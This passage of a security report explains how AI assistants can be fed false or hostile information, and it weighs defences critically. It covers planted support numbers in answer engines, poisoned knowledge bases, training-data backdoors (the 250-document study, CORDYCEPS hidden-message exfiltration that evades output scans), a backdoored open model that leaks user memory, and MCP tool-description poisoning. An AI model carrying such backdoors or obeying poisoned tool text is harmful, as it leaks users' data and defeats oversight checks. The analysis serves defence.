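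The experiment shows that some ways of writing a page work better on answer engines than others. No one has measured how often such a page would beat a genuine one on the open web.

Filters that look for manipulated wording have mixed results. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested 15 methods of raising a text's rank and used another language model as a judge to detect the altered texts. When set to wrongly flag 6 per cent of unaltered texts, the judge caught about three-quarters of those with added quotations or statistics, but only 10 per cent of those rewritten in one other style. Filters that look for unnatural, unpredictable text worked poorly against methods that rewrite a page in fluent prose, because the rewritten page was more predictable than the original.

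Even a perfect detector of manipulated style would miss some planted text, because a fraudster can state a false telephone number in a plain sentence without optimising the wording.

### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026 the security company Vigilance Security published research on a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. The count of 374 brands comes from this research. The fraudsters publish posts, reviews, PDF files and fake support pages with false contact details for airlines, banks, and travel and technology companies. The material includes false telephone numbers, false login links and fake software updates. According to Kurir, the researchers found tens of thousands of such pages.

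According to IlSoftware.it, Ariel Simon, the company's vice-president of research, told Dark Reading that the campaign's operators use both sites that seem authoritative, including those of universities and public institutions, and forums, social networks and reviews. A respected host can help a page get retrieved, and repetition elsewhere makes the number look confirmed. Globes reports that the fraudsters write the numbers with unusual characters, which get past technical filters but which AI systems still read as valid contact details.

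Removing the pages is slow because thousands of new posts appear every day, and archived copies of deleted posts can continue to supply the false number. The brand usually has to ask whoever runs the university site or forum to delete the post.

The technique was in use before this campaign. Gizmodo reported that Aurascape had earlier found planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Aurascape (2025) also published examples of the compromised and abused websites that carried such numbers.

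The planted pages and the researchers' test calls are direct evidence of the fraud, but they don't show how many people it harmed. Accounts of what happens on the calls differ. Globes describes call centres that offer to do a genuine task, such as cancelling a flight, and charge far more than the official fee. Kurir reports that a call could lead to a request for payment-card details, which is the disclosure that matters in the clerk's case.

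The figure of 374 affected brands is also Vigilance Security's own count. IlSoftware.it notes that it is not an independent census and that the campaign's full extent is unknown. The count does not measure how often an assistant returned one of the planted numbers, so it cannot be used to calculate r or g.

The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, and neither accepted them as a security vulnerability. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

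Google's reason is about what its reward programme covers, so it is unclear whether the company would remove the false numbers another way. OpenAI is right that answers vary, but a tester can account for this by asking the same question many times and reporting how often the false number appears. Chen and colleagues repeated their queries for this reason. A false number that appears in one answer out of 20 is still a problem for a company whose customers ask the question thousands of times.

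### Malicious downloads

A false answer can also lead someone to install a program that gives an outsider access. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of fake download sites for free Windows utilities such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor, which report on a computer's hardware. The company has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026. It mostly describes manipulated search engine results, but some users appear to have reached the sites through chatbots.

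Suppose a technician in the clerk's company asks a chatbot where to download one of these utilities, and it gives him a link to a fake site. The file he downloads contains the genuine program and a malicious component. When he opens the program, the component silently installs ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-management tool, and connects it to the attacker's server. Because the utility is genuine, he has little reason to suspect that someone else can now control the machine.

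In the infections Microsoft studied, the attackers used this access to mine cryptocurrency on the victims' graphics cards. Microsoft warns that attackers could later use the same access to steal data, move to other machines on the network or deploy ransomware, but it does not report that these attackers stole data.

The evidence that chatbots sent users to the malicious domains is weaker than the evidence for the infections. In April 2026 Microsoft saw reports that users "may have been directed" to the domains by tools based on language models. Scan records on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and addresses, contained traffic data pointing to chatbots as a possible source of visits. Microsoft also shows one chatbot answer that links to the domains, but cautions that the example does not indicate a systemic fault in any particular service. It gives no count of infections that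 began with a chatbot.

One defence it recommends is a Windows security rule that applies wherever the link came from. The rule can stop a program from running unless the program is common enough, old enough or on a trusted list. It can also block legitimate but obscure tools, so an IT department would need a way to approve exceptions. The department could instead keep its own store of approved utilities and tell the assistant to link only to that store.

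Planted documentation can expose a user's secrets even if the user installs nothing. Luo and colleagues built a website for a fictional cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that sent the user's private access key to the platform's server. They did nothing to improve the site's search ranking. When they asked Perplexity about the platform using eight models, all eight reproduced the code with instructions on where to insert the key. The test was easy for the attacker because no genuine documentation existed to contradict the fake. The researchers also cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after ChatGPT Search gave him code that sent his private key to a fake service.

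### A company's own documents

Many companies connect an assistant to an internal knowledge base, which may include procedures, shared folders, a staff wiki, customer-support tickets and email. The steps are the same as on the web, but the collection is much smaller. If only two documents mention a supplier's accounts department, one planted document may be enough to reach the model and influence its answer. An internal knowledge base is also closer than the web to the PoisonedRAG experiments, in which the attacker could add texts to the collection.

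An outsider can often add a document to a company's knowledge base without a password. Suppose a fraudster sends the company a PDF letter announcing a new contact address for a supplier's billing queries. An employee attaches it to a support ticket, and the ticket system feeds the knowledge base. Weeks later, a clerk asks the company's AI assistant where to send the supplier's account records, and it returns the fraudster's address. The clerk might have examined the letter as a stranger's request if it had come straight to her, but she receives its contents as an answer from her own company's files.

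Employees can cause the same failure, deliberately or by accident. A wiki page that 2,000 people can edit may contain an old number, one copied from a chatbot, or one inserted by a dishonest colleague. Few people in finance may have opened that page before the company had an assistant, but once the assistant searches it, anyone who can edit it can influence the answers the finance department gets.

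Access controls on such systems usually limit what people can read. They stop the clerk from seeing salary records but do not stop her from receiving an answer based on a document that an outsider wrote. Companies therefore also need to limit who can write, by keeping approved procedures in a separate collection that only named staff can change. The assistant can use tickets and emails to answer questions about what a customer said, and the approved collection to answer questions about where to send data or money.

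It is better to keep supplier contacts out of free text. If the company has a supplier register whose changes require approval, the assistant can look up the contact there and copy it exactly. If the register has no entry, it is safer for the assistant to report that than to search the support tickets. The register then becomes the obvious target for attackers, but protecting it is a much smaller task than protecting every document in the company.

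Deleting a planted document may not remove all the false information it introduced. Retrieval systems often keep a processed copy of each document in an index, and the copy can remain until the system updates it. The false information may also remain in forwarded emails or in saved summaries that the assistant wrote. Whoever removes the original needs to search for the false address it gave to find every other document that contains it.

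### Ranking, source labels and agreement

Answer engines already rank sources partly by reputation. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative domains was nearly 50 per cent higher than Google's. Ranking by reputation should help against a newly registered imitation of a bank's site, but much less against a fraudster's post on a university's website, because the post benefits from the university's reputation. Chen and colleagues recommend that engines also examine behaviour, such as suspicious redirections, to detect abuse of respected sites.

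For contact details, a better criterion is whether the source has authority over that fact. A supplier's own website, however obscure, is a more appropriate source for its telephone number than a university forum. An engine can apply this criterion only if it can identify which site belongs to the supplier, and an attacker may also try to falsify evidence of that. A company can address this problem for its existing suppliers by giving the assistant a list of their domains, taken from contracts.

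Provenance labels, which show where a statement came from, are most useful when they appear next to the individual fact and describe who could have written the source. If the assistant labelled the support number "user post on a university website", the clerk would have good reason to doubt it, but a bare link or the university's logo might make the number more convincing. IlSoftware.it notes that an answer can also combine several pages of very different reliability into what looks like one verified statement. Even an accurate label helps only if the clerk reads it, and an agent acting without her would need a rule for which labels to accept.

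Luo and colleagues built a tool that checks the links in an AI assistant's answer for the user and rewrites the answer with warnings. Its best version dealt with 78.3 per cent of the responses that cited a malicious site directly, and the defence removed about 10.7 per cent of the available information. This approach suits phishing pages and malware. A false number in a comment on a genuine university page is harder to catch, because the rest of the page may be harmless.

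Agreement between sources is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose each source has a 5 per cent chance of giving a particular wrong number. If three sources make their errors independently, the chance that all three give that number is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If the same fraudster wrote all three, the chance remains 5 per cent, because the second and third sources add no evidence.

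An engine that favours the most frequent answer can be manipulated by repetition. If it retrieves five passages, of which three are planted, one comes from the supplier and one is irrelevant, the false number wins by three to one, even though a single person wrote all three planted ones. Removing duplicates helps against exact copies, but a fraudster can easily have a language model word each post differently. Spreading the posts over forums, reviews and institutional websites also gets around a rule that counts each domain once.

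Asking another chatbot has the same weakness, since it may retrieve the same planted pages. The clerk can check the answer independently only against a source the fraudster could not have written, such as the supplier's signed contract or an invoice her company paid before the query arose.

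## Poisoned training data

A fraudster can put a false support number into text that an AI company will later collect to train a model. When a clerk asks an assistant built on that model for the number, it may answer from the model's parameters, without searching or giving her a source to check. This can happen even after every page that carried the false number is gone.

An attacker who poisons training data supplies only examples. He has no access to the training software or the finished model, so he controls much less than someone who distributes a model with a backdoor already in it. Most organisations do not train a language model from scratch, but they buy from companies that do, and some fine-tune a model on their own support tickets, emails or program code. Poisoned examples can enter during the original training or during fine-tuning.

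### Why a few examples can be enough

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example. For a language model, the loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a text the model considers almost certain has a loss near zero. If a training set has n clean examples and k poisoned ones, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

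L(θ) = [Σ ℓ(θ; clean examples) + Σ ℓ(θ; poisoned examples)] / (n + k)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and each Σ adds the losses for one group. The poisoned examples account for k / (n + k) of the weight in the average. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, their share is 0.00025 per cent, which looks too small to matter.

However, almost none of the clean documents mention the clerk's supplier, so they have little influence on what the model says about it. Suppose that m clean documents give the supplier's true number after a certain phrase, and k poisoned documents give the fraudster's number after the same phrase. The total loss on these documents is lowest when the model gives the fraudster's number a probability of

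k / (k + m)

The millions of other documents do not appear in this expression. If the true number is in 40 documents and the false one is in 10, the false one gets a probability of 20 per cent. If the true number is in none, the false one gets 100 per cent. The poisoned documents have to contain the same false number, since 250 documents with 250 different numbers would give each number a probability of at most 0.4 per cent.

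An attacker who wants a backdoor chooses a trigger that clean text never contains, so the attacker's examples are the only evidence about what should follow it. The model's general performance stays normal because ordinary questions do not contain the trigger. Even if one question in a test of 10,000 contained it, the score would change by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The expression describes an ideal end point and assumes that the model can treat one phrase separately from similar ones. Real training approaches that point in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of B examples, works out the average change that would reduce their loss, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on a step size η. A poisoned example therefore counts for 1/B of one update. Over a single pass through the data, the k poisoned examples together contribute a change roughly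 proportional to ηk/B, which again does not depend on the total amount of data.

This argument is only a sketch, because developers use different step sizes and batch sizes for different models, and later updates on clean data can slowly overwrite a rare behaviour. It still gives a reason to expect that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

### The 250-document experiment

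Earlier studies of poisoning generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random.

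Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers wanted models that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish after it. They measured the result with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

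The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, with no loss of effect:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

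The same team also taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, using training data that was 0.1 to 5 per cent poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. The ηk/B sketch does not capture this effect because it counts every poisoned example equally.

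The researchers also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, which is closer to what an ordinary company does. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 learned to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

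None of these backdoors stole data or gave access to a network. The team chose gibberish, a form of sabotage, partly because they could measure it during training without further preparation. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a malicious action in a particular setting, needs more documents. It is therefore not known whether 250 documents would be enough to make a company's assistant disclose its files.

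### Getting documents into a training set

One person can write 250 documents, but an AI company still has to collect them for its training data. Some ways of getting them collected are cheap, according to *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with other American agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Some public training sets are lists of links to material on other people's sites. When a site's domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the material, and the next person to download the set receives the replacement. The guidance estimates that about $1,000 often buys enough expired domains to poison a set effectively, and that $60 can be enough for one large collection of images and captions.

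An attacker can also add false text to Wikipedia shortly before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the snapshot includes the text before an editor removes it. The guidance cites an estimate that this method could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues note that this would amount to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is more than 1,000 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data. These estimates do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

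### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, looked for signs that commercial models had already absorbed malicious material. They started from two public blocklists of scam sites and collected text from 28,570 pages that were still accessible. They then used a language model to write coding requests related to each page, and gave these requests to four models released in 2024. The researchers checked every web address in the resulting programs with three detection services, and counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

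On average, 4.24 per cent of the programs did. The rate was lowest, at 3.19 per cent, when Llama 4 Scout wrote the requests and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code, and highest, at 5.94 per cent, when GPT-4o mini wrote the requests and GPT-4o wrote the code.

These rates do not apply to ordinary programming, because the researchers had told the request-writing models to produce requests likely to lead a language model to that particular scam page, using several of the page's keywords. One example request in Chen, Saba and colleagues' conference slides was for code to check in for a flight through "Skyroutez". A programmer asking for help with a spreadsheet or a company database would seldom write anything similar. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models produced malicious code, 1,991 (63 per cent) named a known scam address or domain.

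Chen, Saba and colleagues conclude that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. The model outputs they present are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a model can copy a domain from the request and guess the rest of the address. In one of their examples, the request names a Bitcoin-mixing service by its domain. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 all used that domain in their code, but each gave a different full address.

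The same explanation could account for much of the overlap between models. All four models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, but only 1,119 full addresses. The researchers attribute the shared domains to shared training text, but the models also received the same requests.

Requests that named no scam address are more informative. When the researchers gave seven newer models a selection of these requests, the code they generated contained 1,105 flagged domains that were missing from the original blocklists. Some of these domains probably came from training text, and others may be phantom domains.

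The study also does not show deliberate poisoning. The researchers planted nothing, and a scam page written for human victims can enter a training set through ordinary web crawling. The harm to the clerk's company would be the same whether or not the poisoning was deliberate, but the difference matters for estimating how many attackers are trying to influence models.

The newer models, all from 2025, produced malicious code for 12.9 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 47.3 per cent (DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1) of 1,377 requests. The researchers rightly call this a stress test, because they chose requests that had defeated all four earlier models. Gemini's figure is low largely because it declined 40 per cent of the requests. Of the programs it did write, 22.3 per cent were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7 per cent.

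### The fake Solana service

The $2,500 theft of November 2024, already mentioned as a case of planted search results, prompted the Scam2Prompt study. The victim, a cryptocurrency trader, wanted a program to buy tokens on Pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana network. He published his conversation with ChatGPT, and Chen, Saba and colleagues used it to reconstruct what happened.

ChatGPT's first two scripts were harmless but did not do what the user wanted. He then specified that the program had to buy from Pump.fun, which offers no official interface for other people's programs. ChatGPT wrote code that used a fake one and sent the fake service's server his wallet's private key, which gives full control of the money. A genuine service never needs that key, because the user's computer can sign each transaction and send only the signature.

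The script contained errors, and he corrected it with ChatGPT several times before it ran. The thief emptied the wallet within 30 minutes. heise online's *ChatGPT* points out that a comment in the code showed where to insert the private key, and that he had used his main wallet instead of a test account. He could have noticed the problem during each round of debugging, but he was in a hurry and was trying to make the program work.

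Reports disagree about how the fake service got into ChatGPT's answer. heise online attributes it to poisoned training data. So does Azuma (2024) in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, following Yu Xian, the founder of the security company SlowMist, who described the case as "AI poisoning". But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot included a "sources" section, which indicates that ChatGPT had searched the web.

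The dates support the editor's note. Yu Xian said somebody had registered the fake service's domain only two months earlier. Chen, Saba and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, nearly a year before the registration. If the victim was using that model, it is very unlikely to have learned the address in training. The case is therefore good evidence that people run generated code that gives away their secrets, but it does little to show that training data was poisoned.

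The same material could still poison a later model. The thieves had spread documentation for the fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, which programmers consult and web crawlers may collect. GitHub quickly removed one repository after the victim reported it. Removing a page keeps it out of future searches and collections but does not change a model already trained on it. In August 2025, Chen, Saba and colleagues found the operation still running under a slightly different domain.

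### Making a model reveal other people's records

Poisoning can also cause a model to disclose data without stating anything false. Language models sometimes memorise rare details from their training text, such as a customer's card number, and repeat them to another user. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds examples to a training set can make the model leak more about other people's records in it.

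*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to current language models and to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Suppose the clerk's company fine-tunes an assistant on completed supplier forms, each with a bank account number. A fraudster knows the layout of the form but not the account number he wants, so he gets forms with made-up numbers into the training set. After training, he gives the assistant the beginning of the real supplier's form and asks it to continue.

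The attack depends on raising the loss for false numbers while the company's own training lowers it for the true one. Simply training the model on made-up numbers would mostly teach it that many different numbers can fill the field. Al Mamun and colleagues describe the loss as a landscape, with a height for each possible number. The attacker raises the ground around the true number, so the model has to memorise that number as a single deep hole.

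The connection with disclosure follows from the definition of the loss, since

probability of the secret = e^(−loss)

In a version where the attacker controls the training process, the probability the model assigned to the secret rose from 0.01–0.04 to 0.7–0.92 (loss fell from 3.2–4.6 to 0.08–0.36).

An attacker who supplies only data cannot make the training program raise a loss, so he uses a similar model of his own to calculate an addition to each false form. Ordinary training on the altered form then makes the unaltered form less likely. With this version of the attack, language models leaked up to 86 per cent of the secrets and vision-language models up to 83 per cent. When the attacker controlled training, the highest rates were 100 and 90 per cent respectively.

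The data-only attacker must still know the layout of the record, have a model with the same architecture as the victim's, get his examples into the same training run as the secret, and be able to query the resulting model. A company that fine-tunes a public model on forms submitted by outsiders may unknowingly make all of this possible. The attack cannot extract a company's secrets if the company buys a finished assistant and never trains it on its own records.

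The usual protection against memorised records is differential privacy. The training program caps the influence of each example and adds random noise, so that no single record can change the model much. Al Mamun and colleagues found that this stopped the model from writing out the secret, but they could still recover it by a different method. They asked the model for its loss on many candidate numbers and compared each candidate with its near neighbours, using the score

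(average loss of the neighbours − loss of the candidate) / loss of the candidate

The true number had an unusually high score because its neighbours all had a higher loss. Noise strong enough to hide this pattern made the model much less useful. However, the method needs numerical losses, which a product that returns only text would not supply directly.

### Concealing data in ordinary text

*CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that teaches a model to hide a message in an innocuous passage about an unrelated subject, and to recover messages hidden in the same way. When an attacker who knows the scheme asks a question, the model hides the sensitive data in its answer, which looks like an ordinary paragraph to anyone else. The poisoning is designed to get past an organisation's checks, such as a scan that blocks account numbers in its assistant's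 answers.

This backdoor teaches the model a general method, whereas most tie one fixed trigger to one fixed behaviour. The attacker can therefore choose a new message each time, and a filter has no fixed phrase to look for. With 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the accuracy of the concealed data transfer ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across five models. With 1 per cent poisoned, the attack kept about 90 per cent of its effectiveness.

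A tenth of a fine-tuning set is a large share, equal to 1,000 examples in a set of 10,000. Shao and colleagues assume that the company checks the data with automated tools, and they designed the examples to pass those checks. But the examples explain how to hide and recover a message, so a person who read a sample of them might well notice something odd. The attack also works only if the model can access data the attacker wants, such as a memory shared between users.

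### Provenance and signatures

The NSA guidance recommends recording where each piece of training data came from and every change made to it. It also recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A signature shows who approved a particular version.

Hashes protect well against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the files it hosted. If the training set's list includes a hash of each original file, the downloader can discard any file that no longer matches. A hash does not help if the file was already false when the hash was calculated. Similarly, a signature only shows that nobody has altered a dataset since it was signed, so a signed dataset can still contain a fraudster's number.

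Web-crawled data is harder still to check because, as the guidance acknowledges, it has no original, trusted version to compare with. The guidance suggests accepting a claim only when it appears on many sites, though one fraudster may have put it on all of them. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records can protect itself more easily, because it can find out who submitted each record and exclude those from outsiders.

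Buyers of finished models have to rely on assurances. The guidance advises them to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate has limited value because it does not cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

### Filtering

A filter can stop a poisoning attack without catching every poisoned document. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so removing 60 per cent of a batch of 250 might have been enough. An attacker can respond by writing more documents, but would need about 2,500 to get 250 past a filter that catches 90 per cent.

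The defender also loses clean data when a filter makes mistakes. A filter that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of 100 million clean documents discards a million of them. The NSA guidance calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

Filters can catch random tokens like those in the 250-document experiment because they stand out statistically, but a false telephone number in a normal sentence does not. Shao and colleagues report that their attack still had success rates of up to 93 per cent against defences designed to find or remove backdoors.

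Checking the model's output can catch some of what remains. Chen, Saba and colleagues ran general safety filters over the malicious code from the seven newer models. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of it, and the best filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 8.4 per cent. These filters mainly detect harmful content, and a program containing a scam address otherwise looks normal. Allowing GPT-4o to search the web and telling it to check its own links reduced the share of malicious programs from 50 to 29 per cent.

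The researchers recommend extracting every address from generated code and checking it with scam-detection services before the user sees the program. This is sensible, but their study cannot measure how well it would work, because they defined a malicious address as one that those same services flag. The check would therefore catch every case they counted while missing any scam the services do not yet know about.

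### Clean data and retraining

The guidance also suggests adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. The 250-document experiment, which came out five months later, casts doubt on this advice because extra general clean data did not weaken the backdoors. By the expression k / (k + m), only clean examples about the same subject should reduce the poison's influence. That might help with a known supplier's telephone number, which the company can put into many training examples, but not with a trigger the defender has never seen.

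Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors slowly weakened. How quickly they weakened depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A company therefore cannot assume that a fixed amount of clean training will remove an unknown backdoor.

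Monitoring gives little warning of a backdoor either. The guidance says that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack, while a gradual one usually means that the world has changed. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change. In the 250-document experiment, the fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger and scored about the same on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

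The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on them. This is very expensive for a large model, and the developer first has to know which examples to remove. For a company that has fine-tuned a model on a few thousand support tickets, retraining may take only hours, provided it has kept the original model and a record of who supplied each ticket. Before retraining, the company can also replace account numbers and passwords in the tickets with invented ones ("data masking" in the guidance), so that the model cannot memorise the real ones from those tickets.

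## Downloaded models and tools with hidden behaviour

An attacker who publishes a finished model or tool can check that the hidden behaviour works before releasing it. The attacker then only needs somebody to install it, rather than having to wait for an AI company to collect poisoned training examples.

### What organisations install and what it can reach

A company may prefer to run a model on its own machines so that customer records never go to an outside AI service. Developers publish open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on sites such as Hugging Face. Other people fine-tune these models and publish the results as versions specialised for a particular field. Suppose the clerk's company installs one advertised for invoice work. The original model may have come from a famous laboratory, but anyone could have fine-tuned it.

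An adapter is a smaller file of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a model the company already has. Companies also install tools that outsiders wrote for agents to use.

A model or adapter with a backdoor can reach whatever the surrounding software's tools can reach, because that software carries out the model's requests. At the clerk's company, that might be the ledger and the mail system. A tool is itself a program, so it can also act without the model. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes Idan Dardikman of Koi Security, who says that tool servers have the same privileges as the assistant, including email access and database connections, yet appear in no asset inventory. Koi sells security software, but the point about privileges follows from how such tools work.

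### A specialist assistant that sends out user records

Zhang and Pei (2026) built a model with hidden behaviour in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* and called the attack Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a specialist assistant. A company installs it and connects it to a search tool and to "session memory", a store of what earlier conversations revealed about each user.

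The trigger is a combination of ordinary terms from the assistant's field. When a question contains them, the model requests the stored information about the user, then sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like another search request. The model also runs a genuine search to answer the question, so the clerk might get a correct answer about her invoice and have no reason to suspect anything.

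The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with triggers for livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. In each configuration, they asked the model 1,000 questions containing a trigger, and it made both the memory request and the request to the attacker's server 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of the time. General questions accidentally set off the backdoor 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of the time with one-term triggers, and at most 0.3 per cent with longer ones. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1 per cent. The study used invented user data and ran its tests in isolation, so it shows that the attack works but not that anyone has used it.

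The researchers generated 125,000 training examples with triggers for each field, far more than the 250 documents that were enough in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. Needing more examples would hardly hinder an attacker who runs the training. Fine-tuning took about eight hours on four data-centre processors.

The study tested seven rerankers, which score retrieved passages and keep the most relevant, along with NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which then check the remaining passages for suspicious instructions. None of these defences inspects outgoing requests, so they examined the reply from the attacker's server only after the data had left.

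The bypass rates therefore apply to a further stage, in which the reply steers the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. Replies that openly requested personal details got past reranking and NeMo Guardrails 40.3 per cent of the time, and past reranking and LLM Guard 27.1 per cent of the time. Subtler wording raised those figures to 86.7 and 81.2 per cent.

Zhang and Pei estimate, by calculation rather than observation, that five turns of conversation would yield about 7.8 of the ten details in a user's profile if the user cooperated fully. But their formula, in which one failed turn ends the attack, gives only 5.2 to 6.1 details when applied to their own success rates. Their estimate drops to 2.6 details if there is a 50% chance at each turn that the user loses interest or the trigger drops out of the conversation.

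The attack works only if the model can both read stored user data and contact arbitrary servers. Hosted services that restrict outside connections are less exposed, and so are companies whose invoice assistants have no web access.

### Tool descriptions that redirect data

An agent learns what a tool does by reading the supplier's description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these descriptions reach the model. Client software on the user's side asks a server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the client passes them to the model, usually without checking them. The model then uses the description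 to decide when to call the tool and what data to give it.

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts a false statement or an instruction in a tool's description. Suppose an attacker writes in a currency converter's description that the tool needs the supplier's bank details to choose the right exchange rate. When a clerk asks her agent to convert an invoice total, the agent includes the bank details in its request. The tool's server keeps them and returns the correct sum. Huang and colleagues class this as a form of indirect prompt injection. The poisoned text reaches the model as soon as the company connects the tool, even if the agent never opens an outside email or web page.

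Their threat model lists 57 threats to MCP systems and gives tool poisoning a severity of 46.5 out of 50, though the researchers acknowledge that the scores are subjective. In more informative tests in November 2025, they connected seven clients to four poisoned tools. One tool tried to make the agent read private files and pass on their contents, and another tried to log the user's requests. The third tried to create a link with a disguised destination, and the fourth tried to make the agent download and run a program.

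| Client | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Huang and colleagues recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work. The table gives little reason to prefer them, since three other clients did as well as Claude Desktop, and Cline ran the downloaded program. The researchers also conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their tests cannot establish this because the clients did not all use the same model. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow with Claude Opus 4, while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several of the prevented attacks, the model itself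 refused.

Some of the other results depend on how the test was set up. Two clients prevented the disguised link only because they run in a text terminal, which could not display one. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded program when explicitly instructed to, so that test is weaker evidence of what a poisoned description can do alone. The versions tested are also about a year old.

The more lasting finding is that five of the seven clients did not check a tool's description at all when the tool was connected, and the other two checked it only partially. Some clients ask the user to approve each use of a tool, but a long input can run off the side of the approval window. The clerk could approve the currency conversion without scrolling far enough to see the bank details.

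Relying on the model to refuse is risky. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a test of 20 agents in which poisoned descriptions succeeded up to 72.8 per cent of the time, and the agent that refused most often did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. The two models they name from that test, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. They also cite Hasan and colleagues, who found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. That figure does not show how many of the servers' developers intended harm.

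### An email tool altered after release

In one confirmed case of a malicious tool server, somebody published an npm package called postmark-mcp under the name of Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark warned about the package in September 2025. Koi Security, which discovered the fraud, found that the attacker had copied the genuine tool's code from Postmark's public repository and later added one line.

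The first 15 versions of the package worked normally, and developers recommended it to colleagues. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, secretly gave an outside server a copy of every email the tool sent. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

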